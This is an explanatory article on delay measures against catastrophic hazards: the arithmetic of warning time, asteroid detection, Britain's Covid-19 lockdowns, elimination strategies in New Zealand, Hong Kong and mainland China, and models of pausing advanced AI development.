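# Slowing a catastrophic hazard to gain warning time

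## How a hazard can be slowed and how the time gained is counted

A delay measure is an action that makes a hazard arrive later, grow more slowly, or leave people more time to decide what to do about it. It need not prevent the harm, but it is meant to lengthen the warning time, the interval between learning that a hazard is coming and the harm itself, so that people can prepare. Governments have tried to gain time this way against epidemics, nuclear weapons programmes and global warming, and some researchers now want them to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI). The time gained is easy to overestimate, and most of this section explains how to count it.

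### Why nobody can postpone an asteroid

Warning time starts sooner if a hazard is detected early and ends later if the hazard is delayed. For an asteroid, only early detection is possible, because the orbit sets the date of impact and no human activity contributes to the hazard.

A telescope station in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 late in 2024, and by early 2025 astronomers saw a small but notable chance that it would strike Earth on 22 December 2032. More observations ruled out that impact but left a 4.3 per cent chance of a strike on the Moon. In February 2026, two more observations with the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out the lunar impact as well. NASA (2026) attributed the change to better knowledge of where the asteroid will be in 2032, not to a shift in its orbit. If the asteroid had been on course to hit, the observations would not have delayed the impact. It is about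 60 metres across, large enough to wreck a city, and according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*, planetary defence experts considered even eight years too short to prepare a mission to deflect it.

The options for dealing with an asteroid depend on how early people find it. The National Academies' *Mitigation*, a chapter of a US report on near-Earth objects, sorts these options by warning time. Evacuation and shelter suit a threat of any size that comes with very little notice. Ramming the asteroid with a spacecraft or setting off a nuclear explosion near it takes years to decades of warning. Pulling it gradually aside with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft usually takes decades. The Planetary Society's *Five asteroid deflection techniques to save the Earth* notes that only ramming has been tested on a real asteroid. In 2022, NASA's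 DART spacecraft hit the small moon Dimorphos and changed its orbital period by 33 minutes.

Deflecting an asteroid changes its arrival time by minutes, which can prevent a collision but cannot postpone it for years. A steady push along the orbit makes the asteroid reach the crossing point earlier or later than Earth does. The National Academies count a shift of 15,000 kilometres as a safe miss, which is about eight minutes at 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of such bodies. If the push falls well short, the collision still happens on the same day. An epidemic or a weapons programme can be slowed because it grows through things that people do, and people can do less of them.

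### What a delay measure changes

The simplest effect of slowing a hazard is that it arrives later. A country that restricts travel during a foreign epidemic may get its first cases some days later than it otherwise would, but the disease then spreads just as fast.

A measure can instead slow the growth. If infected people meet fewer others, the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) falls, and the epidemic takes longer to reach any given size.

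Other measures lengthen the time between an alarm and an irreversible decision, without delaying the hazard itself. If a missile takes hours to launch, a president has longer to find out whether the alarm was false. Limits on a country's stock of enriched uranium lengthen its breakout time, the time it would need to produce the material for one bomb, and so give other governments longer to respond. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes something similar for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He favours moving quickly until a sufficiently capable system exists and then pausing briefly before its full release, since developers can learn most about its dangers by testing the real system. In one of his models, they run a new test each time safety work has cut the system's risk by a further 20 per cent. The best policy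 in that model is to release the system early if the tests keep going well and late if they do not, which a fixed delay would not allow. All of this assumes that the people in charge will stop after a bad result.

### The arithmetic of delay

Take a hazard that grows exponentially, with a doubling time T. Somebody removes a fraction x of it, once, and growth then resumes at the old rate. What remains is 1 − x of the original, which has to double log₂(1/(1 − x)) times to get back to where it was. Each doubling takes T, so:

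delay = T × log₂(1/(1 − x))

With a doubling time of T = 3 days, a cut of 90 per cent gains about 10 days and a cut of 99 per cent about 20. The second 10 days may be far harder to gain than the first, since they require removing nine-tenths of what remains after the first cut. The same cut gains more time when the hazard grows more slowly. If it doubles every seven months, a 90 per cent cut gains almost two years.

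This formula also applies to travel restrictions that stay in force, because the outbreak abroad keeps growing. If a country turns away 90 per cent of travellers, the number of infected arrivals returns to its old level once the foreign outbreak has grown tenfold. In *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, Bajardi, Poletto and colleagues (2011) simulated this for the swine flu pandemic using air-traffic and commuting data. Air travel to and from Mexico, where the pandemic began, fell by about 40 per cent, which delayed the first imported case in other countries by less than 3 days on average. A 90 per cent fall would have delayed it by on the order of two weeks.

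The formula comes close to both results. The simulation's reproduction number of 1.75, with its assumptions about how long people stay infectious, implies a doubling time of a little under 4 days. At that rate, a 40 per cent cut in travel gains 2.8 days. A 90 per cent cut gains 10 to 13 days, depending on whether the delay is counted from normal travel or from the 40 per cent drop that had already happened. The gain was just as small early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics of Novel Coronavirus* estimated that, as of 7 February 2020, reduced travel to and from China had delayed a major epidemic in Japan by about 2 days.

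Slower growth follows a different rule. If a measure cuts the growth rate by a fraction s and keeps it there, every remaining doubling takes longer by the same factor:

new time remaining = old time remaining × 1/(1 − s)

Halving the rate at which a hazard develops doubles the time left before it causes harm. This adds twelve months if the slowing starts a year before the harm would have occurred, but only two if it starts two months before.

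Slowing a hazard's growth usually delays distant harms much longer than a one-off cut does. One influenza model, *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, compares the two for a country trying to keep an epidemic out. With a reproduction number of 1.5, cutting the travellers who leave the source country from 400 a day to 10 raises the median delay from 57 days to 83. This 97.5 per cent cut gains 26 days, or about five days for each halving. With travellers kept at 400 a day, lowering the reproduction number from 3.5 to 1.5 raises the median delay from 17 days to 57. A second model, *Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, shows a similar effect of travel. Halving or doubling the traffic between two cities moved the epidemic's arrival by between 1.5 and 7 days.

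The same contrast appears in forecasts of AI. The evaluation organisation METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate. On the March 2025 trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a one-off halving of the time horizon would delay the arrival of systems that can do a month's work by 0.6 years, the time the horizon takes to double. Doubling that doubling time would delay their arrival by a further 4.8 years.

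Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend in this way. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which growth slows from about 2028, they find that the one-month milestone moves from 2029 to 2033. Harder milestones are delayed more, because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The model assumes that computing power is the bottleneck in AI research. If AI systems could speed up that research without more chips by doing the work themselves, the delay would shrink or disappear.

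Few measures last until the harm arrives. A measure that cuts the growth rate by a fraction s for a period D and then ends gains s × D, so six months at half speed gains three months. Stopping growth entirely gains the whole period D. A measure can gain more time than it lasts only if it makes the hazard shrink, as an epidemic does when its reproduction number falls below 1. Suppose cases have been doubling every 3 days and a lockdown makes them halve every 6. After 12 days, cases are at a quarter of their former level and need another 6 days to grow back once the lockdown ends, so 12 days of lockdown gain 18 days.

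### From gross delay to net delay

All these figures are for gross delay, which is how long a measure holds a hazard back while it is in force. Net delay matters in the end, and it is the postponement that remains after subtracting the effects of leakage and rebound. Leakage is the share of a reduction that actors who did not slow down undo, either by continuing the activity or by taking it over from those who did. Rebound is faster growth after the measure ends.

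In a hypothetical example, a dangerous research project is 24 months from completion when its sponsors stop work for 12 months, which is the gross delay. A quarter of the work moves to a laboratory abroad that continues it and publishes the results, so the project advances by three months' worth of work during the stop. The remaining 21 months of work then take only 19, because new equipment has accumulated in the meantime. The project takes 31 months instead of 24. The work abroad (leakage) reduces the delay by three months and the faster work afterwards (rebound) reduces it by two, leaving a net delay of seven months.

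Rebound can erase much more of a delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI company whose computing power doubles every six months whether or not the company uses it for research. In one scenario, the company is 18 months away from AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of that research. If the company halts the research for 12 months and then resumes it as before, it will have four times the computing power when it restarts. Under the model's equations, it then covers the distance in about 11 months and arrives only 5 months late. Rebound has removed more than half of the gross delay, even without a rival.

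The company could avoid this by restarting with one eighth of its computing power in capability research, instead of the half it would have used, and leaving the rest free for safety work. Gan shows that it would then repeat the original schedule exactly 12 months late. The rules for the restart therefore matter as much as the length of the stop. Bostrom also worries that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a general pause on AI, they will create an overhang, unused capacity that allows explosive progress once the pause ends.

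Leakage is harder to put into a formula because it depends on who else is working and how far behind they are. If a rival can reach the same point alone, the leader's pause gains at most the time the rival needs to get there, however long the pause lasts. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's frontier stopped advancing, and treats that year as the longest delay a regulator can accept.

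Any delay measure raises four questions: how much time it gained, net of leakage and rebound; what it cost; what people used the time for; and what happened afterwards.

### When delay is worth having

People can reasonably want a delay without expecting to prevent the harm. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, arguing that people cannot prevent it but can slow it down until the world is ready.

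Time helps if a remedy is on the way, as vaccines were during the Covid-19 pandemic, because people who catch the disease after vaccination are in less danger. It also helps if the capacity to cope is growing. Bajardi and colleagues point out that the two weeks a drastic cut in travel might have gained in 2009 would have allowed health services to improve surveillance and allocate resources, although two weeks was far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Sometimes people also learn more about the hazard, as astronomers did about 2024 YR4, and find that they should respond differently or not at all.

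How much a delay helps therefore depends on how fast people can use the time to build protection. In Gan's AI scenario, the final system without protection carries about 57 times the monthly risk of catastrophe that the regulator allows, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If all the company's computing power goes into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes at least 17. The regulator has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of permitted delay. But if safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, the job takes 34 months and the year of delay is not enough. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the figures show how sensitive the result is to this assumption but little about the true answer.

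A delay is almost useless if no remedy can arrive within it or nobody uses it. It can also do harm, because some dangers build up for as long as people wait. Gan separates the risk of each advance to a stronger AI system from the risk of having the present one in use. Slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, which adds to the risk from use without changing the risk from the advances. Total risk therefore rises unless the extra months produce safety knowledge. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the stopping rule is to wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the rate of the background danger.

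Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when safety work progresses at an intermediate speed. If it goes very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it goes very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths from disease and old age that superintelligence might have prevented. His models mostly recommend delays of a few years at most. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation includes only people now alive, and he acknowledges that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can in theory be right, provided that it lowers the risk of extinction.

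## Britain's first Covid-19 wave in 2020

When Covid-19 reached Britain early in 2020, there was no vaccine or proven treatment. The government first planned to slow the spread so that hospitals would not have to treat everyone at once. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this plan had failed within weeks. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated, and that slowing the spread would still leave hospitals at risk of being overwhelmed. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and to isolate if they or someone in their household fell ill. On 23 March it ordered a lockdown.

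### How fewer contacts flatten the curve

Suppose an epidemic starts with a reproduction number of 2.4. As people recover and become immune, each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease, so the reproduction number falls by itself. It reaches 1 when 58 per cent of the population has been infected (1 − 1/2.4), and the number of people ill at any one time then starts to fall. But those still ill go on infecting others. In the simplest textbook model, in which everyone mixes evenly, the epidemic ends only after 88 per cent have caught the disease.

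If people cut their contacts by three-eighths, the starting reproduction number falls to 1.5. Assuming people stay infectious for 6.5 days on average, cases then double every 9 days instead of every 3.2, so the peak comes much later. At the peak, 6 per cent of the population is infected at once instead of 22 per cent. The total share infected over the whole epidemic also falls, from 88 per cent to 58 per cent, because fewer people are infected at the peak and they pass the virus to fewer others afterwards. That leaves just enough immunity to prevent a second wave when people return to their normal contacts.

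Under mitigation, the reproduction number stays above 1, most people still catch the disease, and immunity ends the epidemic. Suppression pushes the number below 1, so the epidemic shrinks. It prevents far more illness while it lasts, but it leaves nearly everyone susceptible, and the epidemic can start again as soon as people resume their contacts. Suppression therefore has to last until there is another way to prevent a resurgence, such as a vaccine.

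### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, modellers at Imperial College London who were advising the government published *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the best-known comparison of these strategies. They simulated individuals in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community of Great Britain. Their main scenario had a reproduction number of 2.4. They assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die and 4.4 per cent would need a hospital bed, and that 30 per cent of hospital patients would need about ten days of intensive care.

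If nobody took any precautions, which the modellers considered unlikely, 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus and about 510,000 people would die. Demand for intensive care would peak at about 180,000 beds, 36 times the roughly 5,000 that hospitals could provide in an emergency. The best mitigation package combined isolation of people with symptoms, quarantine for their households and distancing for the over-70s. It would cut the peak by two-thirds, to about 60,000 beds, still 12 times capacity. (The report's text gives a factor of 8, based on a more optimistic assumption about how many patients need intensive care.) Even with this package and treatment for every patient, about 250,000 people would die.

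Flattening the curve could not have closed this gap. If 81 per cent of some 66 million people caught the virus, about 700,000 of them would need intensive care under the report's assumptions, for a total of 7 million bed-days. Even if Covid-19 patients filled all 5,000 beds every day, treating them would take nearly four years. Keeping cases within capacity would therefore have meant spreading the epidemic over far longer than anyone expected to wait for a vaccine.

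Stricter measures could leave a higher peak than milder ones if they ended too soon. In the simulations, three months of isolation and household quarantine cut peak demand by 53 per cent. When the modellers added distancing for the whole population, starting early in the epidemic, the reduction was only 33 per cent. Few people had become immune by the end of the three months, so a large second wave followed.

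Ferguson and colleagues recommended suppression, and expected it to last until a vaccine was available, perhaps 18 months or more. They modelled a policy that switched distancing and school closures on when hospitals diagnosed more than 100 new intensive-care cases in a week, and off when the number fell to a quarter of that. With isolation and household quarantine kept in place throughout, this policy held deaths over two years to about 13,000 and peak demand to 1,800 beds. Distancing was in force for 77 per cent of the time.

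The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that Britain did nothing, so the lower toll that followed does not refute it. Its other assumptions can still be checked against later data. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), a study of England that shares several authors with Report 9, estimated an initial reproduction number of 2.8 and a death rate of 1 per cent of infections, both slightly higher than the report had assumed. But it estimated that only about 2.6 per cent of infected people needed hospital treatment, well below the report's 4.4 per cent. The report therefore probably overestimated demand for beds, although not by enough to make mitigation workable.

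### After 23 March

Knock and colleagues reconstructed the epidemic from deaths, hospital records, virus tests and antibody surveys. They estimate that by mid-April the reproduction number outside care homes had fallen to 0.68, so each round of infections was about a third smaller than the one before. If a round takes 6.5 days, seven weeks at that level would have cut new infections by about 95 per cent. The government began to relax the lockdown on 11 May, and by mid-August the reproduction number was above 1 again in every region. The epidemic had gone nearly five months without sustained growth, much longer than the lockdown lasted.

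The change reached hospitals late, because people fall seriously ill days or weeks after infection. Admissions in England peaked at about 3,000 a day at the start of April, and the number of Covid-19 patients in English hospitals peaked at about 19,000 on 12 April. Across the UK, about 3,300 patients were on mechanical ventilators at the peak. That was below the 5,000 emergency beds in Report 9, so by this measure the health service stayed within its capacity.

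However, a count of occupied beds leaves out patients who were never admitted. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), which covers the whole pandemic, concludes that healthcare systems "came close to collapse". The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) reports that Hallett went further, saying "there was clearly overwhelm" and that hospitals could not admit some patients, particularly to intensive care. The health service had entered the pandemic with few beds, most of them already full, and many unfilled jobs.

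Hospitals also freed beds by discharging medically fit patients faster, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* lists among the "extraordinary steps" taken. Knock and colleagues point out that some of these patients went to care homes without being tested for the virus. Infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown had begun to reduce them elsewhere, and care-home residents accounted for an estimated 28 per cent of England's Covid-19 deaths up to 1 August. Visitors and staff could also bring in the virus, so it is not known how many of these deaths resulted from the discharges.

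### What an earlier lockdown might have changed

Hallett summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives her reasons. All four governments underestimated the threat in early 2020, and by the time they considered a mandatory lockdown, it had become unavoidable. She concluded that they should have imposed it a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter or unnecessary if they had introduced the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner.

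The Inquiry estimated that starting the measures a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. This figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues, who estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave and that 25,600 would have died with the earlier start. The second estimate has a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier start might have prevented as few as 10,000 deaths or as many as 33,000. Starting a week later would have raised the toll to about 133,000.

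One week matters this much because infections were multiplying. Once the measures begin, infections decline from the level they have reached, and the deaths that follow are roughly proportional to that level. London provides some evidence for this from outside the simulations. Its epidemic began about two weeks before most of the country's, so it was at a later stage when lockdown started, and its death rate was higher than the national average even though its population is younger. Changing the end of the lockdown has a smaller effect because few people were infectious by then. In the same model, two more weeks of lockdown would have prevented about 8,300 deaths before December.

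The Office for Statistics Regulation raised two weaknesses in the estimate with the Inquiry in February 2026. In its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19*, it objected that the summary of the Inquiry's report overstated the certainty of the result by saying that modelling "has established" the reduction. It had also learned from Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, that the simulation started both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The 23,000 deaths are therefore the estimated result of taking all these measures a week late, and only some of them are due to the timing of the lockdown order. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definite but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

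Fewer deaths by July would not necessarily have meant fewer deaths over the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown would have left fewer people immune, which could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the Inquiry does not claim the pandemic's overall death toll would have been lower.

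### The dispute over what the lockdown achieved

The government ordered a lockdown only a week after issuing its advice, and many people were already cutting their contacts. The time from infection to death varies widely between patients, so it is hard to separate the effects of the advice and the order using death figures. Knock and colleagues concluded that lockdown was by far the most effective measure, but Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, disagrees.

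In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020), Wood used daily deaths and data on how long fatal cases last to estimate when the people who died had caught the virus. His results suggest that fatal infections were already falling several days before the lockdown, although he does not regard this as absolute proof. A large antibody survey, which asked people who tested positive when their symptoms had begun, also supports an early decline. Evidence from Sweden does too, since fatal infections there started to fall shortly after Britain's without a full lockdown.

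Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, then rebuilt the English model to find out why it gave a different answer. Knock and colleagues had let the trend in transmission change only on the dates of important policy decisions, so a gradual change in behaviour could easily look like an effect of the nearest announcement. When Wood and Wit let the trend change at any time and revised some assumptions about how the illness progresses, they found that the reproduction number was probably below 1 before the lockdown. They also concluded that the original model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under other lockdown dates, and the Inquiry later used it to make such estimates.

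*Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of ‘Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response’* (2025) replies that a lockdown can save lives even if infections have already peaked, because it makes them fall faster. During the lockdown of early 2021, deaths fell by 28 per cent a week, halving in about two weeks. If they had fallen by 10 per cent a week, halving would have taken more than six weeks, and about 65,000 people would have died over the period Johnson examines. The 10 per cent rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows how people would have behaved without the lockdown.

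Wood thinks that the measures before the lockdown, perhaps together with people's own caution, were probably enough to bring infections down, so his argument does not imply that reducing contacts was useless. This is fairly close to the Inquiry's view that earlier restrictions might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Wood and the Inquiry differ over whether the lockdown order was still needed when it came. Hallett rejects the criticism that it was wrong. Ministers had little chance of knowing that infections might already be falling, because the advice was seven days old on 23 March and Report 9 estimated that a measure takes two to three weeks to show up in hospital cases.

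Reviews of the international evidence also disagree, partly because they measure different outcomes. The Royal Society's *Packages of non-pharmaceutical interventions with complementary effects unequivocally reduced COVID-19 infections* (2023) announced the results of a review of six groups of measures, including masks and distancing. The review found that the measures reduced transmission when governments combined them. In *Did Lockdowns Work?* (2023), the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke estimated that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States in spring 2020 reduced Covid-19 deaths by about 3 per cent, compared with a policy of recommendations alone.

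Much of the gap comes from which studies each review accepted. The economists excluded studies that use an epidemic model to simulate what would have happened without a policy, because they thought such studies tend to credit the government with precautions that frightened people would have taken anyway. They relied on statistical comparisons between places with stricter and looser rules. Epidemiologists object that these comparisons are also biased, because governments tend to impose strict rules where the epidemic is already bad, which makes the rules look ineffective. They also object that the economists count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, which puts a mask rule in the same category as an order to stay at home.

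The two results can both be roughly right. If most people stay at home once the government advises it, contacts and transmission fall sharply, and making the advice compulsory adds little. The 3 per cent is an estimate of the effect of compulsion, and is little guide to what Britain would have suffered if people had carried on as normal. An average over many countries also hides the difference that the timing of the order makes. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, add that the economic damage may itself shorten lives.

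### How Britain used the time

Better treatment was the quickest benefit of delaying infections. RECOVERY, a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients across the UK to different drugs, reported in June 2020 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving oxygen. People who fell ill in the autumn rather than in March could therefore receive the drug. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1 per cent to 0.79 per cent over the first wave. They attribute this to better care and less crowded hospitals, so part of the improvement came before the trial's result.

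Testing grew from about 5,000 tests a day in mid-March to a capacity of about 500,000 a day by the end of October. That was not enough to stop the epidemic from growing once people were mixing again. The government also built emergency hospitals, but the largest, in London, treated only a few dozen patients in the spring. The health service was short of trained staff as well as beds, and it could not train intensive-care nurses in a few months.

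The UK's four governments did worst at planning for the next wave. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of them entered the lockdown with a strategy for leaving it or gave enough attention to the possibility of a second wave. In August the UK government subsidised restaurant meals. New limits on gatherings in September and regional restrictions in October slowed the epidemic but did not stop it, and England went into a second lockdown from 5 November to 1 December.

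Schools stayed open this time, and the reproduction number fell only to 0.88. Knock and colleagues estimate that without immunity from the spring, the same level of contact would have given a reproduction number of 1.05, and infections would have kept growing. The first wave had therefore made the second easier to control, but it had also killed tens of thousands of people.

Britain gave its first vaccination outside a trial on 8 December 2020, eight and a half months after the first lockdown began and far sooner than Report 9 had expected. Sir Mark Walport, who chaired the Royal Society's review, says in Scimex's *Combining public health measures kept us safe from COVID-19* that the measures "bought time" for vaccines and treatments. But a more contagious variant was spreading in England by December, and in January 2021 the number of Covid-19 patients in English hospitals reached about 34,000,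 far above the spring peak. Offering a first dose to the oldest and most vulnerable took until mid-February. The winter wave killed more people than the first, many of them only weeks before they would have been vaccinated.

The number of people still uninfected when vaccination began is easier to estimate than the number of deaths the delay prevented. According to Knock and colleagues, the share of people who had caught the virus by the start of December ranged from about 8 per cent in the South West to 22 per cent in London. In the Report 9 scenario without precautions, 81 per cent of the population would have been infected, most of them by the summer.

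There is only a rough upper limit on the number of deaths that were postponed until vaccines could prevent them. Wood and colleagues subtract the recorded deaths from the half a million projected in Report 9 and find that the response might have saved about 300,000 lives. This figure includes people whom vaccines saved later, but it assumes that nobody would have taken precautions without government measures. The number of postponed deaths must therefore be lower. How much lower depends on how far people would have cut their contacts on their own, which is also what the two sides of the lockdown debate disagree about.

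## Keeping Covid-19 out until vaccines arrived in New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China

New Zealand, Hong Kong and mainland China tried to prevent an epidemic until people were vaccinated, whereas Britain's measures slowed one that was already under way. Each of the three kept infections near zero for about two years or longer. They all closed their borders to most travellers, but that alone would have gained them only days or weeks.

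### What a travel ban gains

On 23 January 2020 the Chinese authorities stopped travel to and from Wuhan, where the pandemic began. Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, simulated the spread of the virus using data on flights and on movements within China. They estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only 3 to 5 days, because travellers had already carried the virus to several other cities. They found that it helped other countries more at first, cutting the cases they received from mainland China by an estimated 77 per cent in early February. After two to three weeks, however, the number of these cases was growing again, with Shanghai and Beijing among the main sources.

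In the simulation, the number of imported cases also depended heavily on transmission inside China. If travel to and from mainland China fell by 90 per cent and nothing else changed, other countries would still detect 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. If travel fell by only 40 per cent but transmission inside China also fell by a quarter, they would detect 26.

Influenza modelling had produced similar results for years. *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Cooper, Pitman and colleagues, 2006) found limits on air travel to be of "surprisingly little value" unless nearly all travel stopped very early. In one model covered by the review *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, each tenfold cut in imported cases delays an epidemic by 11 or 12 days on average, so stopping 99.9 per cent of them gains only 35 days. In another model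 from the same review, extreme restrictions gain far more time. A 90 per cent cut in air travel delays the export of cases by 13 days, but a 99 per cent cut delays it by 133, presumably because the epidemic at the source can then pass its peak before an infected traveller gets through.

### Why elimination gained years

Once the virus gets past a travel ban, border controls make little difference unless health officials can find and stop each local outbreak, a policy known as elimination.

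If infected travellers start three outbreaks a year and officials fail to stop one in six, it takes two years on average for an outbreak to escape control. A stricter border that lets through a tenth as many infected travellers multiplies that wait by ten, to twenty years, whereas the same cut added 11 or 12 days in the first influenza model. A more contagious variant shortens the wait because more outbreaks escape.

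Being an island helps too. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compared 193 jurisdictions and identified seven that had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, after adjusting for age. Six of those seven were islands.

### New Zealand

New Zealand adopted an elimination strategy in March 2020. According to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*, the country stopped three community outbreaks over the following year with lockdowns and contact tracing. The fourth began in August 2021 with Delta, a more contagious variant, when only 38 per cent of eligible people had received at least one dose of vaccine. Lockdown slowed this outbreak but did not end it.

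New Zealand's government gave up elimination in late 2021 but kept restrictions in place while vaccination caught up. It had set a target of two doses for 90 per cent of eligible people, so the timing of the change depended on the vaccine programme as well as the virus. The country's Public Health Communication Centre dates the shift to living with the virus to February 2022, nearly two years after the elimination strategy began. By then the even more contagious Omicron variant was spreading, and about 95 per cent of people over 60 had received two doses.

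The NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026) that elimination had saved many lives but that the government had not adapted its rules to the later variants early enough. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) reports that the commission also found Auckland's lockdown at the end of 2021 went on longer than necessary.

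According to the commissioners, Covid-19 has caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths since 2020. Excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level, was lower. In *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025) estimate 2,849 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. That is 2 per cent more deaths than expected, compared with close to 10 per cent in many comparable countries. Up to the end of 2022 they find only 899 excess deaths, too few to distinguish from zero. The four-year total depends heavily on which earlier years define normal, and other choices give results ranging from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more.

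### Hong Kong

Hong Kong also kept the virus out for two years. By the end of 2021 it had recorded 213 deaths in a population of about 7.4 million, and according to *Contribution of low population immunity to the severe Omicron BA.2 outbreak*, it had no locally acquired cases between 9 October and 30 December. It had offered vaccines since February 2021, but *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 23 December only 18 per cent of people over 80 had received two doses, compared with 80 per cent of those aged 30 to 59.

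Omicron escaped from quarantine and other controls in Hong Kong around the start of 2022, so the government did not get to choose when the virus would start spreading. Reported cases rose from fewer than 200 a day in early February to almost 77,000 on 3 March. By 21 March, 5,906 people had died. Of these, 96 per cent were aged 60 or over, and most had never had a dose of vaccine. At the peak, 37.7 people per million were dying each day, one of the highest rates any place had reported during the pandemic.

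*Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* suggests that vaccinating old people may have seemed less urgent because the virus had been controlled for two years and the controls were intended to continue whatever the level of vaccination. Singapore treated containment as a temporary measure until vulnerable people were protected, and had much lower mortality when Omicron arrived. This is a plausible explanation for low vaccination among old people, but the effect is hard to separate from that of distrust of the vaccines. In a Hong Kong survey of June 2021, 57 per cent of participants were hesitant about or opposed to vaccination.

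### Mainland China

Mainland China kept its controls longest, from January 2020 to 7 December 2022. One billion people had completed a course of vaccination by September 2021, but vaccination again lagged among the old. In late November 2022 the National Health Commission reported that about 66 per cent of people over 80 had completed a course and 40 per cent had received a booster.

Mainland China did not tie the date it lifted restrictions to a vaccination target. By November 2022 Omicron was spreading across the country despite mass testing and large lockdowns, and people were protesting in several cities. The government eased some rules on 11 November and dropped most of the rest less than four weeks later, at the start of winter. Li (2025), in *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China*, cites an estimate that infections then doubled every 1.6 days. Fung, Liang and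 colleagues (2026) report in *Excess mortality in Mainland China* that official surveillance data suggest about nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January.

The authorities confirmed about 81,000 hospital deaths from Covid-19 between 9 December and 30 January. The count left out people who died elsewhere, and Li reports that it also used a very narrow definition of a Covid-19 death, which excluded many people whose existing illnesses the virus had made worse. Fung and colleagues reviewed four independent estimates of excess deaths nationwide, which range from 0.71 to 1.87 million. In *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated the infections instead and estimated 1.41 million deaths from the disease itself.

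The independent estimates differ so much because China has not published the death registrations that would settle the number. One team asked a sample of families about deaths among their relatives. Another counted obituaries and estimated 917,000 excess deaths among city dwellers alone. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) gives the highest figure, extrapolated from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

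The lowest estimate comes from *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023), which used searches for words connected with mourning and funerals. Fung and colleagues attribute this low result to its high baseline of 2.2 million deaths expected in normal times. But that baseline covers three months, while the two highest estimates cover two. Per month, it is only about a tenth higher than the baselines for those estimates, so the main disagreement is over how many people died.

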